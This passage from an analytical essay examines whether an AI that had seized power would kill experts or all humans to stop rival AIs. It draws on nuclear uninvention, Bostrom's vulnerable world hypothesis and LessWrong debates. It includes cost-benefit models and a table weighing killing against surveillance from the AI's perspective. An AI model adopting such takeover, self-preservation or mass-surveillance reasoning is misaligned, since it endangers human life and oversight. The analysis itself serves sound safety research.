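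Observers disagreed about how long the 2025 killings would delay Iran. The Israeli ambassador said that losing the whole group had set the programme back by a number of years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, said Iran had less qualified substitutes who would eventually get the job done. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said shortly after the war that nobody could undo the knowledge and industrial capacity Iran had acquired. The ambassador was defending his own government's action, but his claim is compatible with Grossi's, because a programme can be delayed for years while the knowledge behind it survives.

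The sixteen months between the war and October 2026 are too short to test either claim, since even the United States needed more than twice as long to build its first bomb. Israel and the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear plants in the same month, and Iran then restricted inspections. Even if Iran makes no progress for years, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the delay came from the deaths and how much from the damage to the plants.

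### Knowing that it can be done

Every later programme in the table took longer than the American one, so knowing that a bomb was possible did not make building one quick. But that knowledge did affect which governments tried. During the Second World War, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and within months the Soviet Union made its modest research effort a top national priority. Many people in France thought only a superpower could manage such a project until Britain tested a bomb in 1952, and the French government committed to building one two years later.

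Knowing that a method works also saves effort, because nobody has to pursue alternatives in case it fails. The Americans had pursued two bomb materials and two types of design at once, unsure which would work. Since both materials and both designs had worked, the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on one of each at first. Such knowledge also helps people persist. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare later programmes to a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle, and so does not conclude after a few falls that it is impossible. Dobson and his colleagues listed the same knowledge among their advantages over the much larger and more distinguished team at Los Alamos.

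Removing experts would not erase the knowledge that nuclear weapons are feasible, because hundreds of millions of people have it and it takes no training. MacKenzie and Spinardi find it hard to imagine that people would ever stop believing this, and they qualify their argument accordingly. They also point out that people in related industries, especially civilian nuclear power, have some of the necessary tacit skills. A ruler who wanted to destroy those skills would have to target reactor engineers as well as weapons designers, and then specialists in several other industries. The list of targets would grow as it did in Burundi, but for a different reason, since it would add people who already had part of the skill and not only people who might acquire it.

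For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not expect the loss of experts to be enough to uninvent nuclear weapons. Uninvention would also require control over bomb materials and a change in what governments want. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) extends the idea of uninvention to the whole system behind the weapons, including its institutions and the meanings people attach to the bomb.

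The loss was not permanent in any of these cases. Recovering Fogbank delayed the warheads by about a year, and three beginners took nearly three years to produce a design on paper. Countries that also had to create the industry needed between four and ten years once the Americans had shown it could be done. But all of this happened in societies with working universities, mines and power grids. No country has tried to recover a technology after losing both its experts and the industries around them. For a technology that depends on as many skilled trades as chip manufacture, the delay could be far longer.

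A ruler might need only a delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if countries had given up their nuclear weapons long enough ago, rebuilding them could take so much time and effort that intelligence agencies would notice before anyone finished. They were imagining a world with open borders and dedicated agencies, but a dominant AI might watch more closely than any agency. If rebuilding a rival AI also took years and hundreds of people, the dominant AI could wait until somebody started, so it would have less reason to kill anyone in advance.

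## Early arguments that dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, 2008 to 2019

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because the material for a bomb is so hard to make. Other technologies might not have that obstacle. Between about 2008 and 2019, several writers argued that scientific progress was lowering the skill needed to do enormous harm, so a danger then limited to a few governments or experts might eventually come from almost anyone. They worried that terrorists and madmen might destroy civilisation, not that people might endanger an AI. Writers in this period also argued that a powerful AI might regard humans as a threat, but they said very little about which humans.

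### Humans as potential threats to an AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI far more capable than any human, with a goal as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. He argued that in many situations it would still have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, because both would help it calculate more digits. He added: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

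In this sentence, Bostrom is confident only about resources. Every human body contains usable matter, so the claim about resources applies to everyone. He does not specify who might be a threat, what they might do, or how long they might remain dangerous. Since he mentions threats to the AI's goals as well as to the AI itself, he may have been thinking partly of programmers who could alter it, who would be a small group.

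*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the book for the related claim that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences. Replacing an AI is close to building a rival, but "us" is as vague as "human beings" about who could do it.

Later summaries of this line of thought tend to emphasise resources rather than threats. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes humans among the resources a superintelligence could take control of. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* predicts that human life will end mainly because an AI would divert energy and materials from human use.

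### Moore's Law of Mad Science

By about 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, had joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He called this the "Moore's Law of Mad Science," after Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

Taken literally, the joke describes a threat that spreads from a few people to many. If destroying the world took an IQ of 160, about one person in 30,000 could do it, or some 250,000 people worldwide. Ninety years later, the threshold would be 100, and half of humanity could do it. Nobody has measured such a rate, and IQ is a poor guide to who could destroy anything. But the example shows that a slow fall in the required skill can hugely increase the number of people who have it.

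### The urn of inventions

Bostrom developed the idea in much more detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and we cannot put a ball back.

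Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball and asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This is physically impossible, but he uses it to work through what a government could do about "easy nukes".

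Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Banning glass and seizing batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then people would have hidden some of both. Even if society collapsed so far that nobody could assemble a bomb, survivors would pass the idea down until someone could make glass and generators again. If they forgot it, later physicists would rediscover it.

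MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for uninvention would not apply to easy nukes, because making them would require no tacit knowledge. A technology that anyone can reproduce from a short description would not be lost if all its experts died.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He and Matthew van der Merwe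 repeat that caveat in a popular version, *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (Aeon, 2021).

Hanson (2018), an economist responding to an early version of the paper, doubted in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way. People often claimed that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. The nuclear record doesn't show one either, since every later programme took longer than the American one. We can use a thought experiment to work out what would follow if a dangerous technology became easy, but not to find out whether any technology is becoming easier.

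### The few who would use it

Most people would never blow up a city, even if they could, but Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or curiosity. The danger depends on how many people are both willing and able. When only a handful of people are able, quite possibly none of them is willing, but if everyone is able, even a very rare motive is enough to cause a catastrophe.

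Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. Even one in a million would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Each could destroy a city alone, and the total damage would devastate civilisation even if they never organised or knew of one another.

He does not derive the rate from data, and one objection is that very few people have ever attempted killing on that scale. The usual counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987. The physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties, some with scientific training. After failing to gain political power in 1990, its leaders, who had been predicting the apocalypse, began trying to cause it. Most members knew nothing of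 the weapons programmes. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands.

Aum is good evidence that some people want to end civilisation. It is also evidence of how hard that is, since a group with money, scientists and several years to prepare fell far short. Large projects need organisations, and every recruit might refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Bostrom can reply that this protection would disappear if one person could do the work, and that Aum would probably have used a far more destructive weapon if it had managed to get one. But this reply assumes that mass destruction could become that easy, which the sceptic doubts, so Aum cannot settle the disagreement.

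### Why picking out suspects would not be enough

A government might try to identify dangerous people in advance, or to reduce their number by changing what people want. Bostrom expects little from the second approach, because with some technologies even one remaining dangerous person would be too many.

If a technology needs more attackers than that, a smaller residual could help, but probably not much. If each attacker could kill a million people, killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 attackers. If each could kill a billion, it would take two. Nobody knows beforehand how destructive a new technology will be, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the old number of attackers was enough and the new number is not. There are about ten doublings between 1 and 1,200, so halving the residual would prevent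 devastation in at most about one case in ten. Bostrom estimates that halving it might reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 percent.

He does grant that screening could help at first. A new technology may require special equipment and training for several years before an average person can master it. During that time, everyone able to misuse it might work in one type of laboratory, and screening applicants for those jobs could reduce the risk substantially. That would leave time to prepare other measures before the technology became easy to use. In this report's terms, the threat would be concentrated at first and diffuse later, and selective measures would work only while it was concentrated.

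He also does not rule out harsher forms of selection, such as locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, such indicators would have to pick out people 10,000 times more likely than average to attack. He suggests that after the loss of a few cities the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every would-be attacker. With 8,000 would-be attackers, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000. That is a small share for a measure meant to save civilisation, but the measure would still fail if it missed a few people with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

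### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against easily misused technology would require states to watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the footage and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone.

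Such a system could work against a diffuse threat because it relies on recognizing dangerous preparations, not on identifying dangerous people in advance. It would work badly if the preparations took only minutes, happened out of sight, or resembled something that people had good reason to do.

Bostrom puts the cost of the system at about $140 per person per year, which he says would be less than 1 percent of world output. The figure illustrates what the system would cost if prices fell that far and is not an engineering estimate. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion a year, which is slightly over 1 percent of world output at market exchange rates and under 1 percent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He argues that savings on police, courts and prisons could pay for it anyway.

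Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He thinks some technologies would also require a strong world government, which might never allow a better alternative if the wrong group captured it. A surveillance system would take years to build but might be needed within days of a discovery, so states would have to prepare it before they knew whether they needed it. Even if it sat idle, people would be constantly tempted to use it. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve its use, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

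Those who favour drastic measures can appeal to the size of the loss. The philosopher Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity could last another million years and that 100 trillion people might live in that time. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Anyone who accepts such estimates could use the same multiplication to justify almost any restriction. Hanson worries about policy made this way, and cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law.

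In a footnote, Bostrom considers whether universal surveillance technology might make rulers more willing to kill their own people. Today mass killing usually hurts a ruler by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. An AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. But he points out that the same police would let the ruler stay in power without mass killing, and that automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. He was writing about human rulers, but a dominant AI would face the same choice.

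### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen has written several essays on the same trend. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) discusses what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to control. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once someone learned enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire could spread across the planet.

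The example is fanciful, but it illustrates latent capability clearly. Once someone understands the chemistry, almost everyone on the planet goes from harmless to dangerous.

The example also shows that the danger depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that it can depend on whether people develop a defence before the weapon. He believes people will probably discover recipes for ruin if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. He does not offer a detailed argument, and suspects people's views depend largely on their training. He thinks physicists and chemists have a strong sense of how much about the physical world may remain undiscovered, and that most economists do not.

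Nielsen's main addition to Bostrom's argument is the role of AI. Working on the most dangerous technologies today takes considerable expertise and resources. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to greatly reduce the amount needed of both, even if it obeys its user perfectly, and so to give groups like Aum the competence they lacked. He answers the objection that few people want to end the world by arguing that many want power over others and may pursue dangerous technologies to get it. Like Bostrom, he sees surveillance as a possible answer, and has sketched a version he calls "provably beneficial surveillance".

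### Would a rival AI be an easy nuke?

These arguments are about destroying things, which is usually easier than building them, so someone who could wreck a city could not necessarily build a powerful AI. Some of the technologies that most worry Bostrom and Nielsen, especially engineered diseases, would not directly harm an AI, although they could disrupt power stations and factories that still needed human workers.

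Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that people should worry less about AI because destructive power is spreading among humans. A harmful superintelligence could do damage only through the systems it was connected to, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and humans already control those systems. Under certain assumptions, the risk it adds falls with the square of the number of people able to collapse civilisation, so doubling that number cuts the added risk to a quarter. His calculation concerns the danger to humanity, but an AI that still depended on human civilisation would face danger from more people as destructive power spread.

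Bostrom's own classification suggests that the ability to build advanced AI is more concentrated. He distinguishes technologies like easy nukes, which give destructive power to almost anyone, from those that give a few powerful actors an incentive to do something catastrophic. He puts a race to develop superintelligence in the second group, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing to a less careful competitor. In 2019, at least, he did not describe such an AI as something lone individuals could build.

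Civilisation survives partly because hardly anyone wants to destroy it, but a large share of humanity might want to be free of an AI that had seized power. Such an AI could not count on only one person in a million being willing to build a rival, so its safety would depend much more on how few people were able to build one.

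## The argument that surviving humans could build a rival AI, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, people who worried about AI had begun to ask directly whether an AI in power would need to fear the next AI that humans built. Much of the debate took place in comments on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers and amateurs discuss the risks of AI. Participants usually wrote about "humans" or "humanity" and rarely asked which humans could build a rival. They disagreed mainly about how much harm a rival could do, and about whether killing everyone would be easier for an AI than watching them.

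### A disagreement beneath Cotra's essay

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that the most straightforward way to train very powerful AI would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions. She meant training one large model on many different tasks, using human feedback. Two commenters then debated whether an AI that took over would have a reason to kill everyone.

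The more pessimistic of the two thought it might, because humans could build a second AI that escaped their control and threatened the first. The first AI would so want to take away humanity's ability to compute. The optimist replied that this did not require anyone to die, because a very powerful AI would find it about as easy to make humans and their future AIs harmless as to vaporise the Earth.

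The pessimist was not sure. The ways of making humans harmless that came to mind seemed complicated, such as a world government that stopped people from building computers, or a special AI whose only job was to oversee the Earth. The overseer might be very hard to build, especially if it had to let people run their own small societies. The pessimist thought killing everyone would be simpler and would surely take less than a day.

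The optimist answered that the AI would not have to stop people from building computers. It would have far more computing power than anyone could assemble from what was left on Earth, so it could easily defeat any AI that humans trained there, without having to watch them very closely.

This answer depends on when the AI faces a rival. An AI that had spread through the solar system might have a trillion times the computing power of anything on Earth. But on the day after a takeover, it would still be running on computers that humans had built, in buildings that humans knew how to find.

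The pessimist accepted that the gap would be enormous but doubted that it would make the first AI safe. An army of a billion soldiers would hardly notice an attack by a hundred, but the pessimist argued that nobody has seen a fight between two AIs when one has a trillion times the computing power of the other. Nine days later, the pessimist made a more modest claim. A poorly equipped rival probably could not destroy the first AI, but the first AI would still have a reason to kill everyone if the threat of a rival would harm it more than the killing would.

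That is a much easier condition to meet. Suppose killing everyone would use a billionth of an AI's resources, and the expected loss from future rivals was a millionth. The AI would be almost perfectly safe, yet if it cared about nothing else, it would still save resources by killing everyone. But the argument then depends on the difference between two very small numbers, and the pessimist admitted to finding the expected loss from rivals confusing to estimate. When both numbers are that small, almost any other reason to spare or harm people could decide what the AI does.

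### Drone police and a self-taught genius

Another comment in the same discussion described how an AI could contain people. Each person would have many small, superintelligent police drones, which could watch constantly and restrain any physical action. The AI would also build controls into every computer and robot. People could otherwise live as they liked, in great wealth, and the whole arrangement would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources. The drones would judge and act on their own, whereas Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance relied on human officers to judge suspicious footage.

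The comment gave vacuum collapse as an extreme example of what the drones would have to prevent. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a disturbance could set off a change that spread at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Nothing in current science suggests that anyone could cause this, but if somebody could, a trillion times more computers would not protect the AI.

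In reply, the pessimist doubted that the drones could contain people for 10^36 years, a rough estimate of how long life could last in the universe. In that time, "some Ramanujan-like figure" might work out the basics of AI in his head and share them. People might also find a hidden place to run the computation, or breed children far more intelligent than any alive today.

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had taught himself mathematics largely from an old book of theorems, sent remarkable results of his own to Cambridge in 1913. A list of the world's mathematicians in 1905 would have left him out, as a list of weapons designers in 1963 would have left out Livermore's three physicists.

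But Ramanujan is a poor model for someone building a rival AI, because he needed only paper. Someone with an idea for an AI would have to tell other people about it and then find a computer. Drones that could not read thoughts might miss the idea but still catch the person at either of those later steps.

The length of time matters more than the genius. Suppose the chance that anyone gets past the drones is one in a trillion each year. Over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.5 percent. If the yearly chance stayed the same for 10^36 years, the expected number of successes would be a trillion trillion, and at least one would be almost certain.

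The pessimist also said that an AI that kept humans alive only until the Sun died would cause essentially the same loss of value as one that killed them now. That may be a reasonable view of what matters, but it does not help predict what the AI would do. An AI that could safely tolerate people for five billion years would have no reason to kill them out of fear in the first fifty years.

An AI could also delay the decision. If it spared people and later found them dangerous, it could still kill them, and would probably be better able to do so by then. But it could not easily undo killing people who turned out to be harmless or useful. Waiting therefore has some value, as long as no rival could appear too suddenly for the AI to respond.

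### Soares's version

Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known form in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which assumes an AI completely indifferent to people. His first reason to expect everyone's death is that such an AI would have a use for the energy in sunlight and living things. He gives the danger that surviving humans could build a rival AI as a second reason, sufficient on its own.

Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another "if left unchecked". He thinks the AI could more easily take people apart for raw materials than build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they made next.

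In the footnote where he claims that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In another footnote he suggests that the AI might kill people to stop them from creating other AIs, even before it had found a better use for their atoms.

He doesn't estimate how hard it would be to kill everyone or to monitor them, and the two tasks have a lot in common. To kill everyone, an AI would have to be able to find people and act in every mine, submarine and mountain village. An AI that could do this would already have much of what it needed to watch them. The advantage of killing is that it would have to succeed only once, whereas monitoring would have to work every year.

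That advantage would be smaller if anyone survived. A few thousand survivors in remote places would give the AI a reason to keep searching, and they would have a much stronger motive to fight back than people it had left in peace. The massacres in Burundi turned some of the people who escaped across the border into radical opponents. An AI that killed almost everyone might therefore still have to do much of the monitoring, although a few survivors would be far less able than eight billion people to build a computer industry.

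Another objection is that people weak enough for such an AI to kill easily would pose little threat to it, so it would not need to kill them in self-defence. Soares's argument is partly an answer to this objection, because the danger it describes comes from what people can build. Mediocre chess players, for example, have written programs that can beat a modern chess program, though nobody could have beaten one by getting a little better at chess.

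Soares's use of "humanity" leaves open whether he thinks a few people or almost everyone could build the next superintelligence. His argument applies to the few who already know how, but his post doesn't extend it to everyone else by showing either that others would learn or that killing everyone would be simpler than identifying the people who could build one.

### What it would cost to spare everyone

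Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote the most detailed reply beneath Soares's post. He thought an AI takeover was fairly likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50 percent than 99 percent. He also thought Soares had explained poorly why it was not closer to 1 percent, and complained mainly that Soares had not used numbers.

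Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from speed, because industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. On the faster timetables he attributed to Soares's colleagues, the delay would be only hours or days.

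To show how small a trillionth is, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's total income is about $100 a year. People already spend far more than that on preserving the environment, sparing strangers they mostly don't care about, and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. A similarly weak preference for sparing humans would outweigh the gain from killing them, though an AI might not like humans very much.

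He thought humans were a serious danger only to weaker AIs, and that the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between powerful AIs. In such a war, industrialising a few days sooner might decide which AI won a large share of everything, so an AI could sacrifice the human habitat to save time, even if it considered no human dangerous.

Soares answered that he did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, which he would still count as killing them. He said he had not thought deeply about the whole question and had meant only to collect the basic arguments.

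In the same discussion, well before his longer estimates of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people if they took over. He later lowered this to about 20 percent. He based his hope for human survival mainly on trade and on AIs being slightly kind, and he did not treat the danger of a human-built rival as a separate cause of death.

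A later exchange came close to addressing whether an AI could monitor people instead of killing them. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that an AI would confine people to the solar system and hold them forever at a low level of technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. A critic replied that neither restriction would be necessary, since the AI could avoid both using few resources. The same critic thought the AI could spare the resources for several AI police per person. These police could also care for people and run the local infrastructure, and they would be copies of security systems that the AI already used everywhere else.

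A rough calculation supports the critic if the AI has captured most of the Sun's output of about 380 trillion trillion watts. A trillionth of that, divided among eight billion people, is about 48 kilowatts each. A human body runs on about 100 watts and a human brain on about 20. If the AI could run a mind as efficiently as a brain does, it could feed each person and still power more than 2,000 guards per person.

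Guards would use a much larger share of an AI's power if it still depended on Earth's power stations. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average, and one 100-watt guard per person would use 0.8 trillion watts, or nearly a quarter of that. The AI could use less power by having each guard watch many people, but it would then monitor them less closely when its lead over a rival was smallest.

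Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, later objected that an AI would not necessarily make a sacrifice just because it was small. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect if it left a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18, a request Arnault would refuse.

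Christiano argued that even a weak preference for sparing humans would matter, because sparing them would take an AI so few resources. He had not claimed that the small amount of resources would be enough without such a preference, which is the claim this objection answers. Arnault would probably not kill a stranger to save $77, even though he would probably not give a stranger that amount either. The two men disagree about whether an AI is likely to have such a weak preference.

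We can express the disagreement as one comparison. Let *M* be the AI's loss from watching people, *R* its expected loss from any rivals they build despite the watching, *K* its loss from killing everyone, and *V* the value it places on leaving people alive, for whatever reason. The AI does better by killing everyone if *M* + *R* is greater than *K* + *V*. Soares thinks *M* is large and *V* is about zero. Christiano thinks *M* and *R* are so small that even a tiny *V* would outweigh them. The pessimist of 2022 needed only *R* to be greater than *K*, but could not say whether it was.

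### Removing experts and watching everyone

The size of *R* depends on who can build a rival. Suppose 10,000 experts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a rival AI in any given year, and each of the other eight billion people has a 1 in 100 billion chance. The experts would build 10 rivals a year on average, and everyone else together would build 0.08, or about one every twelve years.

Removing the experts would eliminate more than 99 percent of this threat, but the remaining 0.08 expected rivals a year would add up to four over the next 50 years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is e^−4, or about 2 percent, so the AI would still have about a 98 percent chance of facing at least one rival.

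If the AI also watches the survivors and stops all but one in a thousand of the rivals they would otherwise build, the expected number of rivals over 50 years falls from 4 to 0.004, and the chance of at least one falls to 0.4 percent. The table compares this with other things the AI might do, using the same invented rates.

| What the AI does | Expected rivals per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
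|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.08 | Almost 100% |
| Removes the experts | 0.08 | 98% |
| Watches everyone, stopping all but 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 40% |
| Removes the experts and watches the rest | 0.00008 | 0.4% |
| Watches everyone, but stops all but 1 in a million of the experts' rivals | 0.00009 | 0.45% |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0% |

In this example, watching everyone equally would protect the AI much better than killing the experts. If the AI were already watching everyone, killing the experts would still reduce its risk from 40 percent to 0.4 percent. But it could get almost the same protection without killing anyone if it watched the experts far more effectively than everyone else. That might be feasible, since there are only 10,000 experts. Even a thousand guards for each would total ten million, far fewer than one for every person on Earth. Nobody knows whether a thousand times as many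 guards would make the watching a thousand times as effective.

The result depends most on the assumed chance of 1 in 100 billion for each ordinary person, which no evidence supports. If the true chance were 1 in 100 trillion, removing the experts would reduce the risk over 50 years to 0.4 percent without watching anyone. For removing the experts to bring the risk below 1 percent, the chance for each remaining person would have to be below about 1 in 40 trillion a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, yet it could determine whether the threat comes from a few people or from almost anyone.

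Giving each person a separate chance is also artificial. If building a rival required a factory for advanced chips, everyone's chance would fall to nearly zero when the dominant AI controlled every such factory, and rise if one escaped its control. The AI would then get more protection from guarding a few factories than from any decision about which people to kill.

Removing the experts could also change everyone else's chances of building a rival AI. Their chances might fall without teachers, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge suggests. They might also rise if people who would have become doctors took up AI research because their rulers had killed the researchers, much as new leaders replaced the dead in Poland.

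The AI would also have to keep watching for as long as it wanted to be safe. At 0.00008 rivals a year, it would have an even chance of facing at least one within about 8,700 years. To keep the risk below 1 percent for five billion years, it could let through no more than about one in 40 million of the rivals that the survivors would otherwise build. This is the pessimist's argument about 10^36 years, applied to a shorter period. It would be strong if a rival remained equally dangerous forever.

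### A lead that keeps growing

Human-built rivals would probably be less dangerous the later they appeared. A month after the takeover, the dominant AI might still depend on a few thousand data centres, but a rival that appeared a century later might be badly outmatched. If the damage that a rival could do shrank quickly enough, the dominant AI's total expected loss could be small even if humans went on building rivals forever.

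Let *h* be the number of rivals expected each year, *L* the damage that one could do immediately after the takeover, and *g* the rate at which that damage shrinks as the dominant AI's lead grows. A rival that appears *t* years after the takeover can do *L* × e^(−*gt*) damage. The expected loss in any short period is the chance that a rival appears then, multiplied by the damage it could do. Adding up these losses over an endless future gives *h* × *L* / *g*.

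The total is finite because each year adds less than the year before. With the experts gone and nobody watching, *h* is 0.08. If the possible damage shrinks by about 10 percent a year (*g* = 0.1), the expected loss over all future time is 0.8 *L*, which is less than the damage from one early rival. If the damage never shrank, the expected loss would reach 4 *L* after 50 years and about 400 million times *L* by the time the Sun died.

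If the AI also gave less weight to the distant future by discounting losses at a rate *r*, the total would be *h* × *L* / (*g* + *r*), so later rivals would matter less, just as they would with a growing lead.

The formula assumes that the AI can suffer losses repeatedly, but it could lose everything only once. If any early rival would overthrow the AI, and the chance of this fell at the rate *g*, the chance that the AI was ever overthrown would be 1 − e^(−*h*/*g*), or 55 percent with the same numbers. If the AI also watched the survivors and stopped all but one in a thousand of their rival AIs, the chance would be about 0.08 percent.

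That risk is low, but much higher than the figures in Christiano's reply. If the AI spares everyone and watches the experts especially closely, *h* is 0.00009. If an early rival could take everything the AI had, and the damage again shrank by about 10 percent a year, the expected loss would be 0.09 percent of the AI's resources. This is about 900 million times the trillionth that Christiano thought an AI would need to spend. An AI that could kill everyone using less than 0.09 percent of its resources would gain by doing so, unless it put more value than that on leaving them alive.

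To bring the loss down to a trillionth, the AI would have to miss a rival only once in ten trillion years, or a rival would have to be unable to take more than about a billionth of the AI's resources, even at the start. The optimist's argument about computing power bears on the second condition. If an AI had a trillion times the resources of any rival, and the damage from a fight was roughly proportional to resources, the loss would easily be small enough. An optimist does not have to believe that monitoring would be almost perfect, but does have to believe that the AI would be very far ahead almost from the beginning, or that it would care noticeably about keeping people alive.

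Someone who expects the AI to kill everyone out of fear has to assume nearly the opposite. Rivals would have to keep appearing despite the AI's surveillance and stay dangerous long enough for its losses to add up. Killing everyone would have to be less of a burden to the AI than those losses and the surveillance combined, and any other reasons for mercy would have to be too weak to make up the difference. Soares's belief that an AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage makes these assumptions less likely to hold, because the sooner an AI is far ahead, the less it has to lose to a later rival. That belief does not weaken his argument about resources.

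The dominant AI's lead might also stop growing, because technology could reach physical limits. The damage a rival could do would then stop shrinking. If that damage levelled off at a millionth of *L*, then with the experts gone and nobody watching, the expected loss over the remaining life of the Sun would be 400 times *L*. If a destructive technology such as vacuum collapse existed, even a tiny rival could do unlimited damage, however far ahead the dominant AI was. But the dominant AI would probably discover such a technology first and know what to watch for.

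A hidden rival might even catch up. An AI with a trillionth of its opponent's resources needs about 40 doublings to match them. If it could build factories that built more factories, and doubled its resources every month, this would take less than three and a half years. But it would have to grow without the dominant AI noticing. It also could not catch up if the dominant AI were growing at the same speed, or had stopped growing because it already held all the available energy and material.

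A growing lead also changes which people are dangerous. If the damage a rival could do shrinks by about 10 percent a year, half of the expected loss falls in the first seven years, when most of the people able to build a rival would be those who already knew how. By the time someone had spent twenty years learning, a rival could do only about 14 percent as much damage as at the start. If the damage instead shrank by a factor of e (about 2.7) every year, that figure would be about two parts in a billion. An AI pulling ahead that fast might have reason to guard against today's engineers for a few years, but it would have almost nothing to fear from children who might later become engineers.

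## Who and what it takes to build frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A dominant AI would have reason to worry about future engineers only if survivors could eventually build a powerful AI from whatever they had left. To build one, developers now need skilled people, written methods and code, the weights of earlier models (the numbers set during training), specialised chips, and electricity.

A handful of companies control some of these inputs, while anyone can download others. Someone who lacks one of them cannot build a frontier model, so the scarcest input limits how many people could pose a threat. But one input can partly replace another. Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and AI systems have begun to do work that used to take experts.

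### Skilled people

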